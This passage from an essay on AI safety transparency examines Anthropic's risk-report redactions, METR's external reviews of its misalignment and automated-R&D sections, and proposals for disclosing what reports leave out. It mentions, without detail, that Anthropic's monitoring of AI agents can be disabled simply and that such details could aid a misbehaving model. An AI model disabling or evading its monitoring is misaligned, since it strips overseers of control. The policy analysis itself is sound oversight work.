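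Anthropic's chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can judge a report to be significantly redacted. The trust can also request an external review of any report. In a full review, the reviewers see everything except what Anthropic has to withhold for legal reasons. They comment on whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any matter to a disagreement. They must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what they like.

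### What METR saw and the public did not

METR's October 2026 review shows why a reader needs to know whether redactions matter. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

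After reading examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The redactions had therefore made a safeguard look better than it was. Anthropic may not have intended this, and there are good reasons to keep such details private. Anthropic discloses in the public version that the monitoring misses some use of AI agents and can be disabled in simple ways. It omits the specific weaknesses to keep them out of search engines and training data, where future models could learn them.

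The review's terms were also less protective than those in Anthropic's policy. The company could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed no conclusions during the company's publication review. They describe their work as relatively lightweight because it relied solely on the internal report.

Five days before the review appeared, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was starting to get access similar to an employee's. It said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators would see the evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions.

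The first results show both the benefits and the drawbacks of this approach. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its rivals move faster. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

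The same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. So evaluators with private access can disagree with the company in public, although readers can't check all of the evidence.

### How much to publish

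Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. Companies rarely make standardised, verifiable claims, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An auditor can check a company's accounts privately because accountants agree on the rules for calculating them. AI evaluators don't yet have such rules, so it helps if many researchers can examine the evidence and debate what it means.

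However, a detailed account of how to disable monitoring could help an attacker or a misbehaving model. Anthropic's concern about accelerating other developers is harder to judge. Faster progress elsewhere could increase the total risk, but secrecy also protects the company's commercial lead, and readers can't tell how much each reason influenced the decision to withhold details.

A developer can often disclose the effect of an exclusion while keeping its details secret. For example, Anthropic could have written, "We have withheld examples that make our monitoring look weaker." This would have corrected the main misunderstanding and given an attacker very little information. If even that is too revealing, an independent reviewer can report whether the withheld material matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four companies, begins with a statement that,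 except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR, but they know they are relying on its judgment of whether the redactions matter.

Length is a weaker excuse for leaving exclusions out, though readers can miss them in a long report as easily as in a redacted one. Anthropic's August report devotes more than 65 pages to misalignment. It lists matters outside the scope of that analysis under their own heading, which is good practice, but the heading is on page 69, sixty pages after the executive summary begins. Most frontier developers do worse, since only three of the twelve that SaferAI assessed scored above 10 per cent for justifying what they left out. A developer could put a one-page table of exclusions beside the summary, with a reason and an owner for each, and keep the full records for readers who want to check them.
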